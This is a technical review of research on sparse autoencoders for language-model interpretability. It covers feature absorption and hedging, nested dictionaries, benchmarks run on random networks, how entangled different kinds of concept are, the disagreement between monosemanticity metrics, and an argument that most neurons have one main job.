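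The original measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the parent together. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already copied the letter to the answer's position. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts and measures partial absorption separately. It compares the main latents' contribution along the probe's direction with the activation's total component in that direction, and attributes the shortfall to other latents.

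### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

Using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption leads to a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When a dictionary has a latent for only one of two correlated features, it can reduce its error by mixing some of the other feature into that latent.

Suppose the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the child on 10%, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points along the parent's direction, the SAE misses the child whenever it occurs, so its average squared error is 0.10. The best direction is the parent plus about 0.3 of the child, which lowers the error to 0.07. The reconstruction then includes a little of the child even when the child is absent, but the error this adds is smaller than the error it removes when the child is present.

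A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't stop a latent from mixing a child feature with its parent. The child never occurs without the parent, so the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one. If the features are only correlated, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing, because a mixed latent would also fire when the second feature occurs alone. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other, and the penalty makes no difference.

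| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few active latents | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Latents | Both concepts have one | One concept has none |
| Relation between the concepts | One nearly always implies the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Encoder and decoder vectors | Change in different ways | Change in the same way |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |

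Researchers can't list the features that a real SAE is missing, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained pieces of the concepts that the new latents represented, the old latents' decoder vectors should lose those pieces. They therefore measured how far the old vectors moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents, so that ordinary drift wouldn't count as hedging.

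Across SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much more severe at 4,096 latents and below, but it occurred even in the largest. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

These results make it harder to tell whether a latent mixes concepts because of the model or because of the SAE. A latent for one chemical element might contain part of another element's direction because the model's directions for the two are close together, as we would expect for concepts that appear in the same contexts. But an SAE without a latent for the second element could produce the same mixture even if the model's directions were at right angles.

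### The wrong number of active latents

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature mixes them if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on five artificial features at right angles, with an average of two active on each input. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. With an average of two active latents, the SAE learned all five features exactly. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of that one feature. This SAE had started from the correct solution, so training moved it away. When the correlations were negative, the added components were negative too.

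The reason is similar to hedging. If an input has more active features than the autoencoder allows active latents, some features go unrepresented. A latent can recover some of what is missing by including part of a feature that often occurs with its main one.

In a larger test with 50 features and an average of 11 active, an SAE limited to five active latents had a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary with the correct features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and by that measure the SAE would rank above the correct dictionary here.

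An SAE with 18 active latents also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct, whereas the limit of five affected every latent. SAEs that began with too many active latents and gradually reduced them to 11 learned the right features, but those that began with too few didn't fully recover.

Mixed latents share components, so their decoder vectors should be more similar. In the artificial data, the average similarity between decoder vectors was lowest at the correct number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As they reduced the number of active latents, similarity began to rise sharply at around 200. Probes that used only a few latents also worked best near that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so their latents may contain pieces of many correlated concepts.

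I would not treat 200 as the correct number. In the 2024 experiments, the best first-letter latents came from SAEs with 25 to 100 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't treat 200 as correct either. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, and they suspect that one setting can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

### Nested dictionaries

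Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few thousand to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In the main experiment, m was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. (The full loss also has a term that keeps latents from going dead.)

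Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes much later. If the "starts with S" latent stops firing on "short", the full dictionary can still reconstruct the word, but the smallest group can't, because it doesn't include the "short" latent. Absorption now raises the loss, so the general latent keeps firing.

The researchers compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents:

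| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | — | About 50% longer |

The Matryoshka latents were also less similar to one another. Switching off the latents for one concept affected probes for other concepts less, so the dictionary separated concepts better. On most measures, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed the same as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

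However, the smallest groups are effectively narrow SAEs, so they suffer from hedging. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder vector, while absorption subtracts it, so in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, the best compromise on several measures was to give each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, although one measure of concept removal favored higher weights. The researchers don't expect any single weight to remove both problems for every concept.

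Nested SAEs can still miss most features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU (which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent) recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%.

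This test may be harder for an SAE than a language model is. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference is typically about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 times the strength of a single feature. The artificial features also had no parents or children, so the test didn't measure the problem that Matryoshka SAEs address. But it shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance even though its latents are largely wrong. Recovery also depended on the training method. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered three.

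### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

If an SAE can create entanglement, it might also create latents that look meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent.

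In many settings, the explanations were nearly as accurate for random models as for trained ones, especially for larger models. They were close to chance only in a control where every token received new random numbers each time it appeared.

A likely reason is that a random transformer still represents a given token similarly each time, so an SAE can learn an easily explained latent for a particular word. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. Latents in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random models mostly kept responding to one token or a few.

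Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values, and in another, the encoder vectors did. In a third, the decoder vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | SAEs with random parts |
|---|---|---|
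| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version still allows substantial learning. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could align these latents with features far more closely than chance would. The result is still a problem for the benchmarks, because an SAE can score well on them even if its decoder vectors are far from the model's features.

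Both studies weaken the argument that an SAE must have found a model's features because most of its latents are easy to explain. They don't show that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, a conclusion Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. Nor do they undermine the evidence from some individual latents, such as the "short" latent. Switching it off changed how a trained model spelled a word, which is an ability a random model lacks. In the 2023 one-layer study, explanations did distinguish trained from random models, which fits the finding that the gap is larger in small models.

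### Deciding whether the model or the tool is responsible

When a latent mixes concepts or misses some cases, the most useful test is to train a linear probe on the model's activations, using labeled examples of each concept that include cases the latent gets wrong. If the probe correctly classifies new examples of those cases, the activations contain a distinction that the latent missed. If even a well-trained probe can't separate the concepts, they may share a direction in the model. They might also be separable only with a nonlinear readout, so a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one.

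A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by removing the probe's direction from the activations, or from a suspected absorbing latent, and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Chanin and colleagues used this method to trace "starts with S" to the latent for "short".

A latent's weights can also help distinguish absorption from hedging. Absorption is likely if the parent's encoder vector has a negative component along the child's direction and the child's decoder vector contains the parent. Hedging is more likely if the encoder and decoder contain the same mixture, but two directions that overlap in the model could produce a similar pattern.

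Retraining the SAE on the same activations can help distinguish these cases:

| Change to the SAE | Absorption | Hedging | Overlap in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More latents | Usually increases | Decreases | Remains |
| More active latents, if there were too few | Decreases | Decreases | Remains |
| Nested dictionaries | Decreases | May increase | Remains |

For concepts that are only correlated, one could also retrain the SAE on text in which they occur separately more often. Hedging should then decrease even though the model is the same, because the correlation is weaker. The SAE's design is also worth changing, since Costa and Tolooshams found that interference between latents in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M activations depended on whether the encoder had its own directions, a bias or freely adjustable vector lengths.

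A final check is to run the whole analysis on a network where the proposed explanation can't be true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends several comparisons, including networks with fully random weights, networks with only one block randomized, and checkpoints from early in training. If the same entanglement appears with random weights, training didn't cause it, but the cause could be the text, the architecture or the SAE.

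Sometimes several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. More data won't show which one matches the model, but interventions might, if the dictionaries predict different effects on the model's behavior.

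## Which kinds of concept stay entangled in sparse autoencoders

Much of what researchers know about entangled latents comes from first letters, cities and chemical elements, because it is easy to check whether a latent for one of these fires where it should. Researchers found that rare concepts often have no latent of their own, and that a parent concept's latent can stop firing when a child's latent fires instead. Other kinds of concept are harder to test. A word can have several meanings, a city has both a country and a continent, and people disagree about what counts as toxic. For each kind, we want to know whether the model itself mixes the concepts or the SAE introduces the mixing.

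### Different meanings of one word

A neuron can look polysemantic when it only detects an ambiguous word, such as "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa measured how much shared words contribute to overlap between neuron activations. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labeled the meanings of words, and compared four kinds of sentence pair:

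| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" as a lender in both sentences | "Bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different words | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, one word with two meanings produced more similar activations than two words with one meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076.

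To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this gap by the gap between the two extreme cases, which are the same word with the same meaning and two unrelated words. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, but it was already 0.71 for the vectors that enter the first layer. Ait Hou and Hwa take the rise from 0.71 to 0.74 as evidence that the model adds to the overlap, but the ratio was below 0.71 in every later layer. GPT-2 therefore seems mostly to reduce overlap that comes from the shared token.

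They then examined public SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. For each word, they counted the latents that fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one meaning. They called a latent sense-blind if it fired for both meanings and its average activations differed by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18% and 36% of the active latents were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer. In GPT-2, having four times as many latents did not help:

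| GPT-2 layer | About 32,000 latents | About 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 33% |
| 2 | 29% | 31% |
| 5 | 24% | 26% |
| 8 | 18% | 22% |
| 11 | 29% | 26% |

These percentages are rough because each meaning had only about ten sentences. With so few, random variation would push about a quarter of the latents with no real preference over the limit and some latents with a real preference below it.

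Ait Hou and Hwa argue that sense-blind neurons and latents encode a word's form and shouldn't count as evidence of superposition. This is convincing for a latent that responds to "bank" and little else, which has a single meaning if we count words as concepts. It is less convincing for their main example, latent 5132 in one of the GPT-2 SAEs, which is too broad to identify any particular word. Its automatic label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it fired on 47.5% of all inputs and was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win".

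GPT-2 itself distinguishes between the meanings of a word. Fewer than 1% of its neurons responded very differently to two meanings, but probes on these neurons identified the meaning with 91% accuracy, compared with 42% for probes on neurons insensitive to meaning. The researchers also replaced the activations of neurons selective for one meaning with their average values. In one such test, this raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other.

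The model is therefore the more likely cause of sense-blind latents, because it represents the word as well as its meaning. A larger dictionary would still need latents for the word. Most of the latents active on a word also responded at least somewhat differently to its two meanings, so the meanings are separable in these SAEs.

Shared words probably explain only part of neuron polysemanticity. Ait Hou and Hwa found that when a neuron labeled polysemantic by standard scores fired on two inputs, the inputs contained the same word about 57% of the time, but they had built the dataset from ambiguous words. Correcting the scores for word form removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5% of these neurons in GPT-2's layer 6 and 10.4% on average across layers, which they consider a conservative estimate.

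### Attributes of one city

If a model stores a city's country and continent separately, we should be able to change one without the other. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested this with 40 cities and four public SAEs. They trained a mask to select latents, then ran the model on a prompt about Toronto with those latents set to the values they would have for Tokyo. If the selected latents encode only the country, the model should now place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

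One comparison swapped individual dimensions of the residual stream, which the paper calls neurons. The other used distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns a rotation of the activations and swaps some of the rotated dimensions. The table shows the layer 1 results for swaps that should change only the country.

| What they swapped | Country changed correctly | Continent stayed correct | Average |
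|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| Latents of the OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Single dimensions | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Latents of an Apollo SAE trained to preserve outputs and later layers | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Latents of an Apollo SAE trained to preserve outputs | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Latents of the Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% |

An average near 70% may reflect very little separation, because swapping everything would change the country every time and leave the continent correct whenever the two cities are on the same continent. The mask for single dimensions came close to this, swapping 89% of the dimensions to change the country. To change only the continent, it swapped 12%, and the continent changed correctly in fewer than half of cases.

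Some of the SAEs also lost information before any swap took place. GPT-2 could correctly name the country and continent of every city in the test, but it answered only 56% of the country prompts correctly when it used the Bloom SAE's reconstruction in layer 1, compared with 95% when it used the OpenAI SAE's.

The success of DAS suggests that GPT-2 stores the two attributes in different directions, which makes the SAEs the more likely cause of the mixing. However, the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities, so we don't know whether the directions DAS found would work for other cities.

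Absorption could explain the mixing, though Chaudhary and Geiger did not test for it. A city in France is always in Europe, so the "France" latent may have absorbed "Europe". Swapping that latent for the "Japan" latent would then change the continent too.

Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to larger models. The version in *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, has two scores. The cause score measures how often an intervention changes the intended attribute, and the isolation score measures how well it leaves other attributes unchanged. For example, a model that now places Paris in Japan should still answer that its people speak French. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that the two scores averaged 0.71 for a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 65,000 latents. The cause score was 0.68, so the isolation score must have been about 0.74.

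These results show that the problem isn't limited to GPT-2, but the averages for the two models aren't comparable because the tests cover different entities and attributes. Measuring how much of the mixing in Gemma comes from the SAE would require comparing the SAE with a supervised method on the same model and prompts.

### Abstract and concrete concepts

"Justice" may be more entangled than "table", because it doesn't refer to a single thing and occurs in many different contexts. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, but neither tests this directly.

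Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, searched Gemma 3 models for latents that track how people relate nouns to the senses, emotions, social life and other kinds of experience. For each of 426 nouns, they had another model write ten sentences ending in that noun. They then removed the noun and recorded which latents were active just before Gemma would have produced it. They counted a latent as a candidate if it typically fired for at least five nouns from one category, such as social nouns.

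They then compared the candidates' activations with people's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales. For most scales, the best latent had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. Choosing the best of many latents inflates these correlations, but not enough to explain them, since the highest correlation among 10,000 unrelated latents would be only about 0.15 across 751 nouns. The correlations were lower for space, quantity and time.

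Raising the best latents also made Gemma 3 4B mention more properties of the matching kind when it described abstract nouns. But the latents weren't specific to their categories, and some fired on words outside them. The study can't show whether "justice" has its own latent, because the five-noun rule excludes latents for a single noun.

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure abstractness by how much context affects a latent. They calculate how strongly a small change to each earlier token's vector would change the latent's activation, then convert these influences into shares pₜ that add up to 1. The latent's nonlocality is the entropy of the shares, averaged over many passages:

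H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

H, the entropy of influence across tokens, is 0 bits when a single token has all the influence and 5 bits when 32 tokens have equal influence. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for the name "Robert" was near the low end, and a latent for expressions of uncertainty had an H of 5.0 bits.

To check the nonlocality measure, Lin and colleagues inserted words that usually activate a latent into unrelated passages. Some latents fired on the words alone, while others fired only in the right context. In pairs with one latent of each kind, the context-dependent latent had the higher nonlocality 73–84% of the time.

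This shows that SAEs have latents for contextual concepts as well as for single words. Lin and colleagues give the example of two latents about beauty. One might respond to the word itself and have low nonlocality, while the other recognizes a description of something beautiful and has high nonlocality. Nonlocality therefore does not measure how abstract a noun is, and a latent for the word "justice" could be as local as one for "Robert".

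There is no good evidence yet that abstract nouns are more entangled than concrete ones. Researchers could test this directly by matching abstract and concrete nouns by frequency and counting how many in each group have their own latent. They have already done a similar count for elements and animals in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Toxicity, writing style and private information

These categories matter for controlling a model's output, so researchers would like to have one latent that detects or changes each of them. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, developed a score for how close an SAE comes to this. They use texts with and without the concept and train small decision trees to classify them from the latents. The score combines three things:

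- a₀ is the accuracy of the best single latent.
- The local score is 2(a₀ − a₁), where a₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after they remove the first. It is high if no other latent can replace the best one.
- The global score is 1 minus the average improvement in accuracy from using more latents. It is high if the best latent is enough by itself.

The overall score is

a₀ × (local + global) / 2

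A perfect latent has a score of 1. In an example with a public SAE for Llama 3 8B, the best latent classified 75% of the texts correctly. Removing it lowered accuracy by only about five points, which gave a local score of 0.10. The global score was 0.79, and the overall score was 0.34.

A score of 0.34 is worse than it looks, because a concept that no latent could detect at all would still score 0.25 overall, with an a₀ of 0.5, a local score of 0 and a global score of 1.

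But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that latents are polysemantic. Suppose that a third of toxic texts are insults, a third are threats and a third contain slurs, and that an SAE has a perfect latent for each. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, the best latent has an accuracy of 67%, and removing it makes no difference because the next one is just as good. The overall score is below 0.3, even though every latent has one meaning. A low score may only mean that the category is broader than any single latent.

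Härle and colleagues also trained SAEs with an additional loss that reserves one latent for each labeled concept. These guided SAEs scored much higher and steered the model more effectively, so the activations contain enough information to separate the concepts. Ordinary SAEs therefore more likely score low because of their training method, which provides no incentive to represent toxicity with a single latent. However, a latent trained on labels is much like a probe, so its success doesn't show that the model itself has one feature for toxicity.

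### Matching structure in two domains

Boiling water corresponds to 100 °C and icy water to about 1 °C, so a model might use the same features for the words and the numbers. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* that Gemma 2 2B represents this correspondence in a way that sparse autoencoder latents don't capture.

They built a vector for each of 18 water words and each degree of temperature by averaging the model's activations on texts that mention the concept and subtracting the average for texts that don't. They then calculated the difference between the vectors for two concepts in the same domain, which they call a move. For example, the move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C.

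Corresponding moves pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. But the two sets of moves had similar internal arrangements, so if two water moves were close, their temperature counterparts tended to be close too. The rank correlation between the two arrangements was 0.62. When the temperatures were randomly reassigned, the correlation averaged 0.31 and rarely exceeded 0.41.

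To see whether latents reflected the connection, Cowley and colleagues used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and listed the 20 most active latents for each concept. Boiling water and 100 °C had none in common. They measured overlap by dividing the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.016 for matching concepts and 0.012 for other pairs. One shared latent gives an overlap of 0.026, so both kinds of pair shared less than one latent on average. The shared latents were broad, such as one for winter weather and clothing that fired for ice, snow and the corresponding temperatures.

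Water words and temperatures are not entangled in this SAE. It separates them so well that someone who read only the lists of latents would miss the connection. The more likely cause is how the model represents the relation, because each latent stands for a direction and the two domains share almost no directions. A researcher can still find the relation by comparing how the directions are arranged, as others have done for the circles of months and days.

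The evidence for the matching arrangements is fairly strong because they also appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B, at every layer tested. The metaphors of argument as war and importance as size gave similar results in all three models, but the results for ideas as food were less reliable. Only two or three of ten pairs of professions matched. The evidence about latents is weaker because it comes from one SAE at one layer and covers only the 20 most active latents.

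### How researchers measure monosemanticity

The studies above use different measures, and some of these measure different properties. Reconstruction error and sparsity, the two most common measures of an SAE, don't test for meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* points out that they don't show whether a latent can distinguish two meanings of one word.

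In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared a unit's activations across labeled categories, such as sports news and business news. They first listed the 80 most active units for each category and measured how many were on every list. For four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was about 38% for the model's own dimensions and 18% for the latents of a 16,000-latent SAE.

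This measure can mistake a unit that is always active for a polysemantic one. It also treats a unit as shared even if its activation is clearly higher for one category than for another. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore developed a concept separability score, which compares the full distributions of activations. For k categories, a unit's score is

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the k distributions differ. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table shows the average for Gemma 2 2B.

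| Categories | Model's dimensions | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Types of encyclopedia entry | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of name | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

SAEs improved separability for every set of categories, but least for emotions, possibly because the emotions in a text overlap more than its topics do. These scores don't show whether the labels, the model or the SAE limited the improvement for emotions.

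Part of the improvement may come from how the score treats rare latents. A unit scores 1 if all its activations belong to one category, so a latent that fires on only one text scores 1 whatever it represents. Larger dictionaries usually have more latents that fire this rarely.

Interventions provide better evidence that separability is useful. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the model fail on one category without affecting the others. When they suppressed only the activation values typical of the target category, intervening on SAE latents was more precise than intervening on the model's dimensions in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched units off completely, it was more precise in only 19 of 40. So many latents must still contribute to more than one category, even if their activations differ between categories.

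Most other studies use automated interpretability, which tests how well a language model's explanation of a latent predicts its activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how a polysemantic latent can pass this test. Suppose a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens, but its explanation mentions only Socrates. If the test uses 100 random tokens, there is a 99% chance that neither appears, in which case the explanation correctly predicts that the latent is inactive on every token.

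An alternative test gives the judge three examples, with low, medium and high activation, and asks it to rank them by activation. Under this test, an example about Los Angeles would count against the explanation. Random guessing would produce the correct order 17% of the time.

Zhang and Wang applied this test to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. They also measured each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation. The judge ordered the examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs, but it suggests that the latents with the most influence on an SAE's description of a text are not the easiest to explain.

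Even this test doesn't penalize every latent with several meanings. If the explanation were "Socrates or Los Angeles", the judge could order the examples perfectly. The test measures whether an explanation is accurate, so someone still has to decide whether it describes one concept.

Latents can also look monosemantic and still be hard to change separately. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fired together, but their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either vector to the model's activations changed its predictions in almost the same way.

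### Why the scores disagree

The earlier example of insults, threats and slurs shows how two reasonable measures can give opposite results for the same SAE. An SAE with one perfect latent for each would do very well on automated interpretability, which measures whether each latent has a clear explanation, but badly on Härle and colleagues' score, which measures whether each concept has a single latent. Combining the three latents into one for toxicity would raise the second score, although some people would call the new latent polysemantic.

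Some monosemanticity scores need labeled concepts, and others need another model to judge explanations or compare examples. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither labels nor an embedding model.

Chanin tested how well the measures in SAEBench agree. For four SAEs with very different designs, the average correlation between the measures' rankings was 0.44. For four similar Matryoshka SAEs, it was only 0.08, so the rankings were almost unrelated. When he trained each of the four variants three times, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those measured reconstruction. The city-attribute average was one of the seven, but its cause score was not.

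Two other measures, which test whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, had a more serious problem. With 500 latents removed, scores on both got worse as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

A small difference in one score is therefore weak evidence that one SAE is less entangled than another. Comparisons between kinds of concept are even less certain, because researchers have usually tested each kind with a different measure, model and SAE.

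| Kind of concept | Main finding | Likelier cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of one word | 18–36% of active latents respond about equally to two meanings | The model, which also represents the word itself | Moderate: nine models for neurons, but only two small ones for SAEs |
| A city's country and continent | Swapping latents to change the country often changes the continent too | The SAE | Moderate for GPT-2 small, weak for larger models |
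| Abstract and concrete nouns | Some latents track broad types of experience, but nobody has compared dedicated latents | Unknown | Very weak |
| Toxicity, style and private information | In one example, the best latent was right 75% of the time and others could nearly replace it | The SAE's training, or categories that are too broad | Weak |
| Emotions | SAEs improve separability less than for topics or names | Unknown | Weak: one score that may favor rare latents |
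| Water words and temperatures | Matching concepts share almost no latents, although their arrangements agree | The model, which represents the relation by arrangement | Fairly strong for the arrangement, weak for the latents |

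## The case that most neurons have one main job

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too polysemantic to study. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence for this view. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in modern networks have one main job, so researchers can study them directly without first training a second network to untangle them. Several other studies from 2026 support parts of this argument, while others found neurons with several meanings.

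### The vision evidence reread

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the example that introduced superposition, in which InceptionV1 seemed to store a car signal in several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to the essay, no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. The network therefore gains nothing by storing the signal there, and the circuit is no longer evidence for superposition. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in print.

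Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and the weak tools of the time. Cammarata also trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural features that researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In that version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

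Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons makes unrelated concepts share them, the smaller networks should instead have had more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

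I find this the most informative experiment in the essay because it varies the number of neurons directly. It is evidence against the idea that small networks combine unrelated things, but not against every form of superposition. In the toy models, correlated features merged into a single direction when there were far too few dimensions, and a broad "car" neuron could have formed the same way. An image classifier also has to distinguish far fewer things than a language model, so its shortage of neurons may never become as severe.

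Neurons in older networks may be harder to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier older than InceptionV1, single neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components. This result fits both the superposition account and Cammarata's view that the problem came from early architectures.

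### How a neuron grows

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron extends its job to related cases, then to cases related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

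Training might make one neuron respond to different phrases because the same output is useful after each of them. For example, a neuron that fires on "diy" adds a vector that makes words about home repairs more likely. That vector is also useful after "do it yourself", so strengthening the neuron's response to that phrase lowers the loss without requiring a new neuron.

The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper on image models that Cammarata co-wrote, but Cammarata had not yet tracked how neurons develop during training. For the essay, Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret. They expanded to cover related concepts rather than picking up unrelated ones.

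A long enough chain of related steps can connect almost any two concepts, so a plausible story about a neuron in a trained model is weak evidence. Checkpoints from training provide a better test. If "diy" is the link, the neuron should respond to it before it responds to "do it yourself". A neuron that started responding to both at once, or to two concepts with no link between them, would be a counterexample.

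### What the 90% counts

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do a single main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. Neurons with a plain ReLU have only a positive side, but most current models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product:

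a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector that the neuron reads from the residual stream, and g and u are learned vectors. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that turns 4 into 3.93 and −4 into −0.07, so the first factor acts as a gate that is either open or almost closed. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign of the activation a. The neuron then multiplies its output vector w by a and adds the result to the residual stream, so a positive activation adds a multiple of w and a negative one subtracts it.

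Suppose cats push a neuron to 3 and cars push it to −3. An audit that counts each pole separately would record two poles with one job each, even though two unrelated concepts share the neuron. The opposite pairs in the toy models have the same arrangement. So the 90% figure doesn't rule out this form of superposition unless someone also checks whether each neuron's two poles are related.

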